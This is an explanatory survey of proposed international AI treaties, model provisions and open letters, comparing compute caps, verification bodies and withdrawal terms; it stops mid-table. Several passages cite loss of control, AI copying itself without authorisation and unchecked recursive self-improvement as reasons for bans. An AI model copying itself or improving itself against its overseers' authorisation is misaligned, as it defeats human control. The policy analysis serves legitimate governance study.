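# Draft texts and model provisions for an international AI treaty

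## What a draft treaty is and what it has to contain

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Since 2023, researchers, think tanks and campaign groups have published proposed texts for a treaty on advanced artificial intelligence. Some have fourteen or fifteen numbered articles, including inspection rules and a withdrawal clause, while others state their demand in a sentence or two. No state has adopted any of them. The central aim of several drafts is to limit how powerful an AI system may become. The only AI treaty that states have concluded, the Council of Europe's framework convention, sets no such limit.

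### How a treaty comes about

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the rules for making treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its name, so a "convention", an "agreement" or a "protocol" can each be a treaty.

Delegations first negotiate a text until they settle its wording, and then adopt it. Adoption requires the consent of every state that helped draw up the text or, at an international conference, a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting. It fixes the wording but does not bind any state to the treaty's obligations. Signing may come months later. For example, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a convention on cargo documents on 15 December 2025 and left the signing to the second half of 2026.

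For most treaties among many states, a government that signs takes on only one duty, as the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains. It must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to join. (A government that signed a cap on AI training and then launched a project far above the cap would arguably breach even that duty.) The government commits to the treaty itself by ratifying it, which means depositing a formal instrument with the depositary, the treaty's official keeper, who is often the UN Secretary-General. The gap between signature and ratification leaves time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, but a vote in parliament does not bind the country internationally until the government makes that deposit. A state that never signed can usually join later in a single step, called accession.

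Even a state that has ratified a treaty has no further obligations until the treaty enters into force, on terms the treaty itself sets. The compute-cap treaty drafted in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would enter into force 60 days after only two states had ratified it, so two countries with no AI laboratories could bring it into force between themselves. Each would then be a party, with a duty to perform the treaty in good faith.

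A person needs a state's authority to take these steps on its behalf, and an unauthorized act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign for a country, and so can anyone carrying a document of "full powers" from one of them. A privately written treaty therefore has no legal force, however closely its wording resembles a real one. It can become law only if governments take it up, negotiate over it and go through the stages themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. It accepts that the parties to a real agreement should draft it themselves, with negotiation and expert review.

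### The parts of a treaty

Drafters of AI treaties mostly follow the familiar order of contents in arms control treaties. The compute-cap treaty and the text by Scher and colleagues (here called the MIRI agreement) have the same eight parts.

| Part | What it does | Compute-cap treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Gives the reasons and the purpose | Preamble | Preamble |
| Definitions | Fix what the rules cover | Article I | Article II |
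| Obligations | Set bans, limits and duties | Articles II, IV, VII, IX | Articles I, IV, V, VI, VIII |
| Institutions | Create the bodies that run the treaty | Article VI | Article III |
| Verification | Lets parties check on one another | Articles V, VIII | Articles VII, IX, X |
| Disputes and breaches | Settle quarrels and answer violations | Article XII | Articles XI, XII |
| Amendment and review | Keep the rules up to date | Articles III, X | Articles XIII, XIV |
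| Final clauses | Cover joining, entry into force, leaving, official languages | Articles XIII, XIV | Article XV |

A treaty's preamble usually creates no duties, but it affects how the treaty is interpreted. The Vienna Convention requires a treaty's terms to be interpreted in their context, which includes the preamble and any annexes. The preamble of the MIRI agreement opens with alarm at the prospect that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Article I forbids activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence. If two parties disagreed about whether a medical research project did so, the preamble would support a more cautious reading.

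Two drafts can match on a row of the table and still differ greatly. Scher and colleagues' draft creates its institutions in the text itself: an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a technical body beneath it. Miotti's draft only obliges states to negotiate in good faith to create an agency (Article VI) and a protocol on outside investigators (Article V). A country could therefore ratify Miotti's compute-cap treaty and comply with it fully without being subject to inspection.

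Drafters also leave much of the technical detail to annexes, which are attachments to the main text. The MIRI agreement leaves the exact definition of an AI chip and the details of how officials would monitor training to annexes that nobody has written yet. Scher and colleagues describe many of the numbers in their main text as guesses that need further study. They included them to make the draft concrete, but think such details might well belong outside a real agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, leaves the specifics of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

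### Four kinds of document

Proposals for an AI treaty come as complete draft texts, model provisions, treaty outlines and open letters. These forms differ in how much the author had to decide.

A complete draft text is a whole proposed treaty, set out in articles, that negotiators could in principle use as a starting point. It must specify who votes, who pays and how a member leaves. A model provision is a sample clause on a single problem, such as protecting whistleblowers, that negotiators can adopt or adapt. They can also take individual clauses from a complete draft. Scher and colleagues expect that in practice several separate agreements would cover the subjects of their fifteen articles, much as the IAEA's statute, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the American–Soviet arms reduction treaties cover different aspects of nuclear weapons.

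A treaty outline describes in ordinary prose what a treaty should achieve. In October 2023, Miotti and two co-authors outlined an international organisation that would oversee a moratorium on AI development above a certain amount of computation. A month later, the draft compute-cap treaty, which Miotti also worked on, set out a similar moratorium as obligations and gave the limit as a number.

An open letter calls for a result and collects signatures. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and strong public support. Because such a letter is short, people who would argue for weeks over inspection rights can all sign it. Their signatures are therefore decent evidence that they are concerned, but weak evidence that they would agree on any particular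 treaty.

### The technical vocabulary

Most of the drafts regulate AI through the computation that goes into it, so reading them requires a few computing terms. A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers begin with pre-training, the stage that uses the most computation, in which the model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Post-training then refines the model's abilities and behaviour. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers.

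Whether a treaty restricts only training or also inference, which is the running of a finished model, determines which AI systems people could still use. The MIRI agreement limits new training and aims to leave current AI applications available. The compute-cap treaty also forbids possessing or using any system above its limit. But the distinction between training and inference is less clear now that developers get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. A limit on training alone does not prevent this, and Scher and colleagues concede that such methods could weaken the MIRI agreement if governments wait too long to adopt it.

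Training is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, considers total training FLOP a useful proxy for what a model can do, since models trained with more computation tend to score higher on tests. Both drafts set the threshold for their ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 500 times that threshold.

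The two bans count operations differently. Computers can store a number in 32 bits, 16 bits or fewer, and shorter formats let a chip do more operations per second. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Read literally, this definition excludes 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the major laboratories now widely use 8-bit arithmetic for training. A company using these shorter formats could argue that even an enormous training run involved hardly any FLOP. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher.

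AI chips are processors specialised for this arithmetic. They are not sharply distinct from other advanced chips, so the MIRI agreement mainly counts capacity, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the speed of a single Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI calculates the same unit from 8-bit operations, which usually makes little difference when comparing chips. The measure is rough because memory and the links between chips also affect real performance. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that takes both into account.

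FLOP measure an amount of work, while H100-equivalents measure how fast a set of chips can do it. Under the MIRI agreement, any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They were roughly a millionth of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of that year, which Epoch AI estimates at 16 million H100-equivalents. At full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which the agreement requires officials to approve and monitor training. They would take two years to reach 10²⁴, where training is banned, and a thousand years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. The limit on chips backs up the limit on training, because someone using an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could break the ban only very slowly.

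Three further terms describe how capable a system is, and all are harder to specify than a chip count. "Frontier" models are the most capable at a given time. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses the word for any model that ranked among the top ten by training computation when it was released. That definition suits a database but would be awkward in a treaty, because the threshold moves as developers train larger models. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than people at all or nearly all of those tasks.

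The drafts need a definition of superintelligence that a lawyer could apply. Miotti's definition covers AI that exceeds human-level performance "in most or all domains". It names some domains that might count, such as planning, social skills and scientific research, but gives no test for when a system has passed the human level in most of them. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so they add a presumption that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in violation of the training limits is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, inspectors would rely on the FLOP count instead of the definition.

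### Why write a treaty that no state has asked for

MIRI accepts the usual objection to texts like its draft agreement, which is that governments do not want to sign them. It argues that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis or a near miss, and that leaders will then need something prepared. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that many policies lack support right up to the moment they gain it. No state has asked for such a text, but individual legislators have shown some interest. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies an earlier version of the agreement, reports that members of both houses of the US Congress had asked which concrete proposals would help.

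Villalobos and Maas observe in *Beyond a piecemeal approach* that very few proposals for governing AI internationally have discussed treaty models or design. AI is also a hard subject for a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) points out that older treaties restrict things states can define, limit and monitor, whereas the most important effects of AI may come through the other systems it changes.

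Writing out the articles tests an idea by exposing problems that an open letter demanding a worldwide ban can avoid. The trouble over 32-bit arithmetic, for example, becomes clear only when a call for "limits on computing power" is turned into a definitions clause. Scher and colleagues found that their definition of AI might cover spellcheckers. They also had to consider Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but whose political status complicates its membership of any treaty. They suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

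A cap on computation also needs a second obligation to stay effective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a cap fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP would after two years permit a level of ability that once took nine times as much computation. The drafter has to lower the cap regularly, restrict research into better methods, or accept that the ban will weaken. Miotti chose yearly reviews of the threshold, while Scher and colleagues chose limits on research, which they admit are controversial and normally a bad idea.

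Private drafting cannot show whether states would accept the result, because no opposing delegation takes part. The earlier MIRI text also says that its authors are not well-versed in international law. Scher and colleagues base many of their clauses on older treaties, but they claim only that such precedents prove a mechanism feasible, not that it would work for AI. The recent diplomatic record is discouraging. According to the Arms Control Association, negotiators at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty struck every reference to AI from the draft final document, and the conference still ended without consensus.

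## The published texts, their authors and their purposes

The proposals were published in two periods, autumn 2023 and March 2025 to January 2026. Some are only outlines, but they are included here because later drafters borrowed from them or disagreed with them.

### From October 2023 to March 2025

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, published on 13 October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a consortium with a single secure facility, the only place in the world where developing advanced AI would be allowed. A moratorium would bind everyone else. Miotti was then at the AI company Conjecture, Jason Hausenloy was at a school in Singapore, and Claire Dennis was at Princeton University. They were concerned that an AI system could escape human control. They imagined the United States and China championing the project with a small initial coalition, and promising early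 on that every other country could join.

Hausenloy and colleagues left aside both the political feasibility of MAGIC and the legal rules it would need. They suggested that the United States and the few other countries that oversee most advanced development first impose moratoria at home, and that a treaty then build on those national bans. They justify such a drastic step by arguing that an AI system can gain abilities quickly during training, so inspectors who test only the finished model may be too late. They also acknowledge that many independent research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central laboratory.

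The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) dates from the same year and describes itself as a treaty blueprint. The open letter linked to it, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, suggests limits on training computation that tighten over time, a joint safety laboratory modelled on the European physics centre CERN, shared access to safe models, and a commission to monitor compliance. Later reviews of treaty proposals cite TAISC.

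In November 2023, Miotti and Akash Wasil published the compute-cap treaty, formally titled the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. It has fourteen articles and is open to all states. The preamble covers human misuse of AI as well as loss of control, and ranks the danger with nuclear war and pandemics. Miotti and Wasil offered the text as a template, and Wasil invited others to strengthen it.

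Article II of the draft treaty bans human-level AI outright, in addition to capping computation. Article VI allows a future agency to lift the cap once it has compelling evidence that it can build such AI safely. But no clause ends the outright ban at the same time, so the parties would still be forbidden to build human-level AI after the agency lifted the cap.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposed in 2024 that general duties come first and detailed rules later. In March 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed the proposals made since 2023 in a 34-page paper, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, and recommended what they call a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could exceed a compute threshold only if they accepted audits of their models, information security and internal governance. A network of AI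 safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. The paper's announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, treats American and Chinese membership as essential. The paper offers recommendations rather than treaty articles, and anyone drafting the articles would have to define unacceptable risk.

### How the MIRI text changed

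MIRI published several versions of its draft in under a year. Scher (2025) presented one with sixteen articles in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, dated 26 August 2025, shortly before the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. The annotated version on the book's website has fifteen articles and is titled Treaty on the Prevention of Artificial Superintelligence.

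The online draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency, modelled on the organisation that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. All parties would sit in its conference, a council of fifteen would supervise the agency, and a technical secretariat would do the daily work. MIRI chose this design to show what could work if a wide range of governments came to see the danger. In its notes, MIRI concedes that governments might not want to give an international organisation so much authority, or might suspect it of serving its most powerful members. It suggests starting with only the United States and China as an alternative.

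By November 2025, Scher and colleagues had adopted that alternative, replacing the agency with a coalition under the American–Chinese Executive Council. They still want nearly every country to join. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American–Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years. They expect the two powers to bring in most other states by using their influence, offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and, where necessary, imposing sanctions.

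The November text treats a developer in a third country differently from the online draft. Suppose a university in Brazil wants to train a medium-sized model, below the ban but large enough to need monitoring. Under the online draft, Brazil would report the plan to the agency, and thirty days of silence would count as approval unless the agency asked for more time. The November text requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are present at the facility, and either side can refuse. The coalition's technical body would also pass information about the training run to Washington and Beijing, whereas the agency would have kept it confidential unless it found a violation. In return, the council's members would pay the coalition's regular budget, whereas the online draft divides the regular budget among all parties.

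Scher and colleagues also narrowed the ban on research. *Article VIII* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website restricts research into better methods for building frontier models, training methods that spread the work across many sites or run on consumer hardware, all AI approaches beyond machine learning, such as purely logic-based AI, and advances in making AI chips. The November version concentrates on certain research related to machine learning, but the coalition could extend the ban to other approaches if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. However, the November version controls permitted training more strictly, since monitored runs could use only techniques from an approved list, which the online draft does not have.

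MIRI also became more open to gradual steps. The online draft advises against beginning with measures that only keep a future halt possible, because MIRI considered the situation already out of hand. The November paper includes a staged plan that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, which makes it more useful to a government that is worried but unwilling to stop AI development now.

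The wording also changed from "Treaty" to "Agreement", and in most places from "shall" to the present tense, so that "shall not develop" superintelligence became "does not develop" it. Lawyers usually reserve "shall" for binding duties and avoid it in political pledges. A government that wanted to avoid its obligations might exploit the softer wording, although the text still has parties, an entry into force and rules on withdrawal, as binding treaties do.

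MIRI published an article-by-article summary in May 2026. On 15 July 2026, the paper by Scher and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI. This version is sixteen pages long and has the same abstract as the November one.

### Texts from 2026

A treaty text published on 26 January 2026 has nearly the opposite aim. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of governments jointly build AGI and eventually superintelligence. An appendix sets out the treaty in about a thousand words of plain English, under headings instead of numbered articles. The new organisation would be called Intelsat for AGI, after the intergovernmental body that ran a shared satellite network.

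It would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share sensitive intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of advanced chips. The United States would hold just over half the votes. China could join later, and the draft leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. The arrangement would be temporary, and members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

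Forethought presents the text as work in progress on a line of research its author does not plan to continue. The author expects many of the specifics to be wrong and calls the choice of founders unjust to most of the world's population, but doubts a more representative group is feasible. The draft lacks terms for withdrawal or entry into force, and one passage sets conditions for "members" in good standing when it evidently means non-members.

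Another 2026 proposal, *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, builds on MAGIC. It calls for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The organization's decision-making would at first resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, the 1950s body through which six countries pooled control of their heavy industry. The proposal is a strategy report rather than a treaty text.

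### Halting, capping or sharing development

None of these proposals rules out advanced AI permanently, but they differ on who may keep developing it in the meantime and what evidence would justify going further.

The MIRI agreement would prohibit progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after years of successful research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would also want expert agreement that the methods work and strong controls on misuse. They reject the idea that an international body could safely take over development today, because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, with or without a treaty.

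The compute-cap treaty and the conditional treaty both tie further progress to evidence of safety, but they place the burden of proof differently. Miotti and Wasil's compute-cap treaty keeps its ban in place until an agency is convinced that it can build more powerful systems safely. The conditional treaty allows supervised development to continue unless the institutes find an unacceptable risk. If the tests are inconclusive, the compute-cap treaty keeps the ban and the conditional treaty probably lets the developer continue. That makes the conditional treaty easier for companies to accept, but its effectiveness depends on the quality of the audits. MAGIC expresses doubt that audits would be enough.

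MAGIC and the Forethought draft would both move the most advanced AI work into a joint project, but at very different speeds. Hausenloy and colleagues would begin with models no more capable than those of 2023, and would stop whenever they could not prove a system safe. The Forethought author worries most that one country could use superintelligence to establish a dictatorship, and wants several governments to act as a check on the project. Members would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The author accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because it would also give the project a large enough lead to pause for a few months at critical moments.

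Scher and colleagues think that even a five-year pause might be too short. The choice between their text and Forethought's therefore depends heavily on how hard alignment is, on which expert estimates vary widely. If a few careful months would solve the problem, a halt of decades would impose enormous losses, but even a well-governed joint project would end in disaster if the problem needs decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge their plan's drawbacks, which include lost benefits from AI, losses for industry and investors, and some risk that authoritarian governments would abuse the monitoring. They argue that racing ahead also poses a greater risk of authoritarian abuse, since it could leave superintelligence in the hands of a few people.

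Governments could also combine these approaches. The agency in the compute-cap treaty would research powerful AI as well as police it, and Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for ending the halt. But MIRI left any joint project out of its online draft, reasoning that states can agree to stop a race without agreeing on what should come afterwards, and that asking for both would make a treaty harder to reach.

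### Treaties drafted by chatbots

Scher and colleagues used language models for some of their research and drafting, although people wrote most of the text and reviewed all of it. Legal scholars in a Chicago study asked chatbots for entire treaties. For example, they asked both ChatGPT and Copilot for a treaty banning AI from nuclear command and control that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council could sign.

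ChatGPT's draft defined the main terms, forbade AI from automating a decision to launch nuclear weapons, and kept it out of the command infrastructure. It allowed AI to handle logistics and to supply analysis to human decision-makers, within limits. Early-warning systems could use AI if they were separate from command systems. For compliance, the draft proposed a verification mechanism under the United Nations, yearly reports and inspections by independent experts. The scholars considered it a very credible first draft that contained almost everything they would have expected. ChatGPT took about fifteen seconds to produce a draft, while they would have needed at least several days.

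The scholars then asked ChatGPT how an American diplomat might persuade China to join. It produced eight arguments, including the danger that AI could cause escalation through miscalculation. To reassure China that the United States would not cheat, it suggested a domestic law against AI in American nuclear command. The scholars also asked it to draft an extradition treaty between the United States and China. The draft allowed refusal on grounds that are unusual in American practice but suited to the two countries, such as a risk of the death penalty or political persecution.

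The scholars judged the drafts favourably, but no negotiating team tried to use them. The drafts also leave open where advice to a commander ends and command begins, which is probably the point nuclear powers would dispute most. In a separate test on unwritten international law, the chatbots sometimes cited sources that did not support their claims. Asked to prove that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a 200-mile territorial sea, ChatGPT supplied irrelevant material and eventually replied that it had no evidence. Those systems are now well out of date, so their errors are weak evidence about current systems. The finding about speed has become more relevant, because anyone can now obtain plausible treaty language in seconds. The more valuable part of a text like the MIRI agreement is therefore the commentary in which its authors defend their choices.

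### The texts compared

The entries for TAISC follow the components in the related open letter. "Open" means that the proposal leaves the point to negotiators.

| Text | Scope | Main obligation | Institution | Way of adapting | Exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (October 2023) | Advanced AI above a compute limit | Stop all such development outside one joint facility | The consortium itself | Lower the limit as methods improve | Open |
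| TAISC (2023) | Training of any AI model | Stay within international compute limits | Compliance commission and joint safety laboratory | Lower the limits over time | Open |
| Compute-cap treaty (November 2023) | Civilian and military AI, including possession and use | No systems above the cap and no human-level AI | Agency still to be negotiated | Yearly review of the cap | Six months' notice, with reasons |
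| Conditional treaty (March 2025) | Models above a compute threshold | Accept audits, and pause if the risk is unacceptable | Network of AI safety institutes | Flexible structure that follows new research | Open |
| MIRI online draft (2025) | Training, chips and a wide range of research | No superintelligence and no training above set limits | International Superintelligence Agency | Agency head can change technical limits for 30 days; council must then approve | 12 months' notice; surrender or disable large chip clusters |
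| MIRI agreement (November 2025) | Training, chips and a narrower range of research | No superintelligence and no training above set limits | American–Chinese council and technical body | Same 30-day power, but either country can veto the change | Withdrawal under Article XV |
| Forethought draft (January 2026) | The largest training runs | Support the joint project, and get its approval for such runs | Intelsat for AGI | Permanent arrangement to replace the treaty by 2045 at the latest | No withdrawal clause |

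## Open letters and coalitions calling for a treaty

Far more people have signed calls for an AI treaty than have helped draft a treaty. The signatories include Nobel laureates, former presidents and senior staff of the largest AI companies, who give the idea political weight that a small research group cannot. But few of the calls contain wording that negotiators could use in a treaty, and the most widely signed one does not mention a treaty.

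### The October 2023 letter

Tolga Bilge, a British forecaster and master's student in mathematics, organised an open letter calling for an AI treaty just before the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted in November 2023. Bilge was also the lead author of TAISC, a blueprint for such a treaty. The signatories listed in PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese AI governance expert Yi Zeng, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Luke Muehlhauser, a board member of the AI company Anthropic. The signatories wanted the summit to set up a working group that would develop a blueprint from four components.

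The first component is a set of global limits on the computation used to train any one model, with a procedure for lowering them as training methods improve. The letter does not specify the limits or who would set them.

The second component is a "CERN for AI Safety", a joint laboratory where countries would pool money and researchers. The letter also describes it as a platform for safe AI development, which leaves open whether the laboratory would build advanced models itself. A treaty would have to settle this, because a laboratory that builds such models might need an exemption from the limits in the first component.

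Third, the letter proposes access to "safe APIs". An API lets outside software use a model without holding a copy of it. Countries and companies could use models whose abilities stay within estimated safe limits, which would give them less reason to race to build their own. The letter does not say who would make those estimates. The press release does not list this component.

The last is a commission to monitor compliance, which the press release compares to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison suggests inspections, but the signatories did not specify inspection rights or penalties.

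In his published comment, Bengio said governments should agree that companies building systems above some level of computation must be demonstrably safe. This would let companies exceed that level if they met the condition, whereas the letter's thresholds are limits that no one may exceed. The conditional treaty and the compute-cap treaty later differed in the same way.

### The red lines call and its deadline

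In September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a think tank, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. A red line here means a prohibition on something too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. More than 200 people signed initially, and more than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed. Signatories include the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Joseph Stiglitz, former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Tsinghua University computer scientist Andrew Yao and the Chinese AI company Z.ai.

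The call itself names no red lines. The organisers give examples separately and say they endorse none of them, because scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions together. Some examples would restrict what people may do with AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, or deploying systems that pass themselves off as human. Others would restrict what AI systems can do, such as copying themselves without authorisation or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction.

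The examples vary in how close they are to treaty language. The nuclear example is nearly ready, since the American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Another would forbid developing any AI that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of it. This might outlaw publishing a model's weights if read strictly, because nobody can shut down every downloaded copy. A third would forbid systems that significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", so a company could comply by having a manager authorise the work.

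The organisers are firmer about the structure of a treaty. They want a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent body appointed by the parties. They also report that participants in six workshops across five countries repeatedly identified the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, offensive hacking and the safety of children. This is mild evidence of agreement at best, because the campaign convened the workshops itself and people can agree that an area is dangerous without agreeing on what to forbid.

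By early December 2026, governments had reached no agreement on red lines. There was also little sign of the campaign's easier goal for the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), issued on 21 September, came closest. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission used it to call for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In Paris on 9 November, governments and companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, which are useful measures but not prohibitions (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*).

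On 24 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking for a global framework, and he wanted it within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). On that schedule, states would finish almost a year after the campaign's deadline. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 national statements at that autumn's General Assembly mentioned AI, whereas four years earlier five did. The United States was a larger obstacle than any lack of attention, since its representative told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

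The organisers responded with a narrower request, the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which they published with AI Safety Connect on 24 September. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. The statement asks governments to limit RSI until it is safe, using a common threshold that independent experts verify. It also asks for an authority that can enforce the rules, and for auditors who choose their own tests and may publish the results. The statement closes the authorisation loophole in the earlier example but still doesn't specify a value for the threshold.

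### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American advocacy group, launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatures soon after the launch in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and the AI Safety Newsletter later put the total above 50,000.

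The signatories are unusually varied, even for an open letter. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

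The statement is more specific about when to lift the ban than about how to impose it, and does not say whether national laws or a treaty should do so. FLI's materials also define the banned AI in two ways. The introduction to the statement describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the announcement says "most". A system that surpassed everyone at science and programming but not at persuasion or politics might meet the second definition but not the first.

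In a poll of Americans that FLI published at the same time, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because someone who wants more regulation may still want their country to develop it first.

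### The campaigns for a ban

PauseAI, an international network of activists, campaigns for a treaty that would pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely. It has also signed the red lines call, which does not ask for a pause, and endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside trade unions and religious groups.

The British-based group ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence outright. Its *Superintelligent AI* defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Because this definition is based on power, while FLI's is based on ability, it might cover a system that was weak at many tasks but extremely good at cyberattacks. More than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support the campaign. So does Mary Robinson, the former Irish president, although her endorsement asks only for an international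 agreement that "includes the risks" of superintelligent AI. Robinson also signed the red lines call and FLI's statement, and in September 2026 she argued for global governance again in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), written with a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog.

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, made the fullest argument for a ban treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), published in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international ban based on "trust but verify". Each party would prevent development on its own territory. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, the parties could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence sharing.

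Miotti argues that such a ban would be enforceable because advanced AI depends on a narrow industrial base. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML builds the machines needed to make them, and Nvidia produces most of the leading designs. Large data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. He points out that the Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images.

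Miotti also warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. This is a good reason to act soon, but the article does not propose limits on research, which the MIRI agreement uses to address the same problem. He answers the objection that agreement with China is unrealistic by noting that people once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is weaker than it looks because he wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, whereas several countries built nuclear weapons during those decades.

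The article is less exact than the compute-cap treaty Miotti helped draft three years earlier, since it contains no FLOP limit and no test for when a system counts as superintelligent. He returned to the subject in September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026).

Other campaigners in 2026 asked for different things. More than 60 organisations and experts wanted a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. That would stop work on models well short of superintelligence. A July report by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors recommended a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan in which several companies would keep moving towards superintelligence,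 but slowly and without secrecy. FLI turned to national law. Its chief executive, Aguirre, asked every country in *Statement* (2026) to license advanced AI, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt the most dangerous work, including recursive self-improvement, and bar unsafe companies from its market. A government could adopt all four measures without a treaty.

### Which demands became clauses

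The complete drafts already contain versions of some of these demands.

| Demand | Source of the demand | Closest treaty text |
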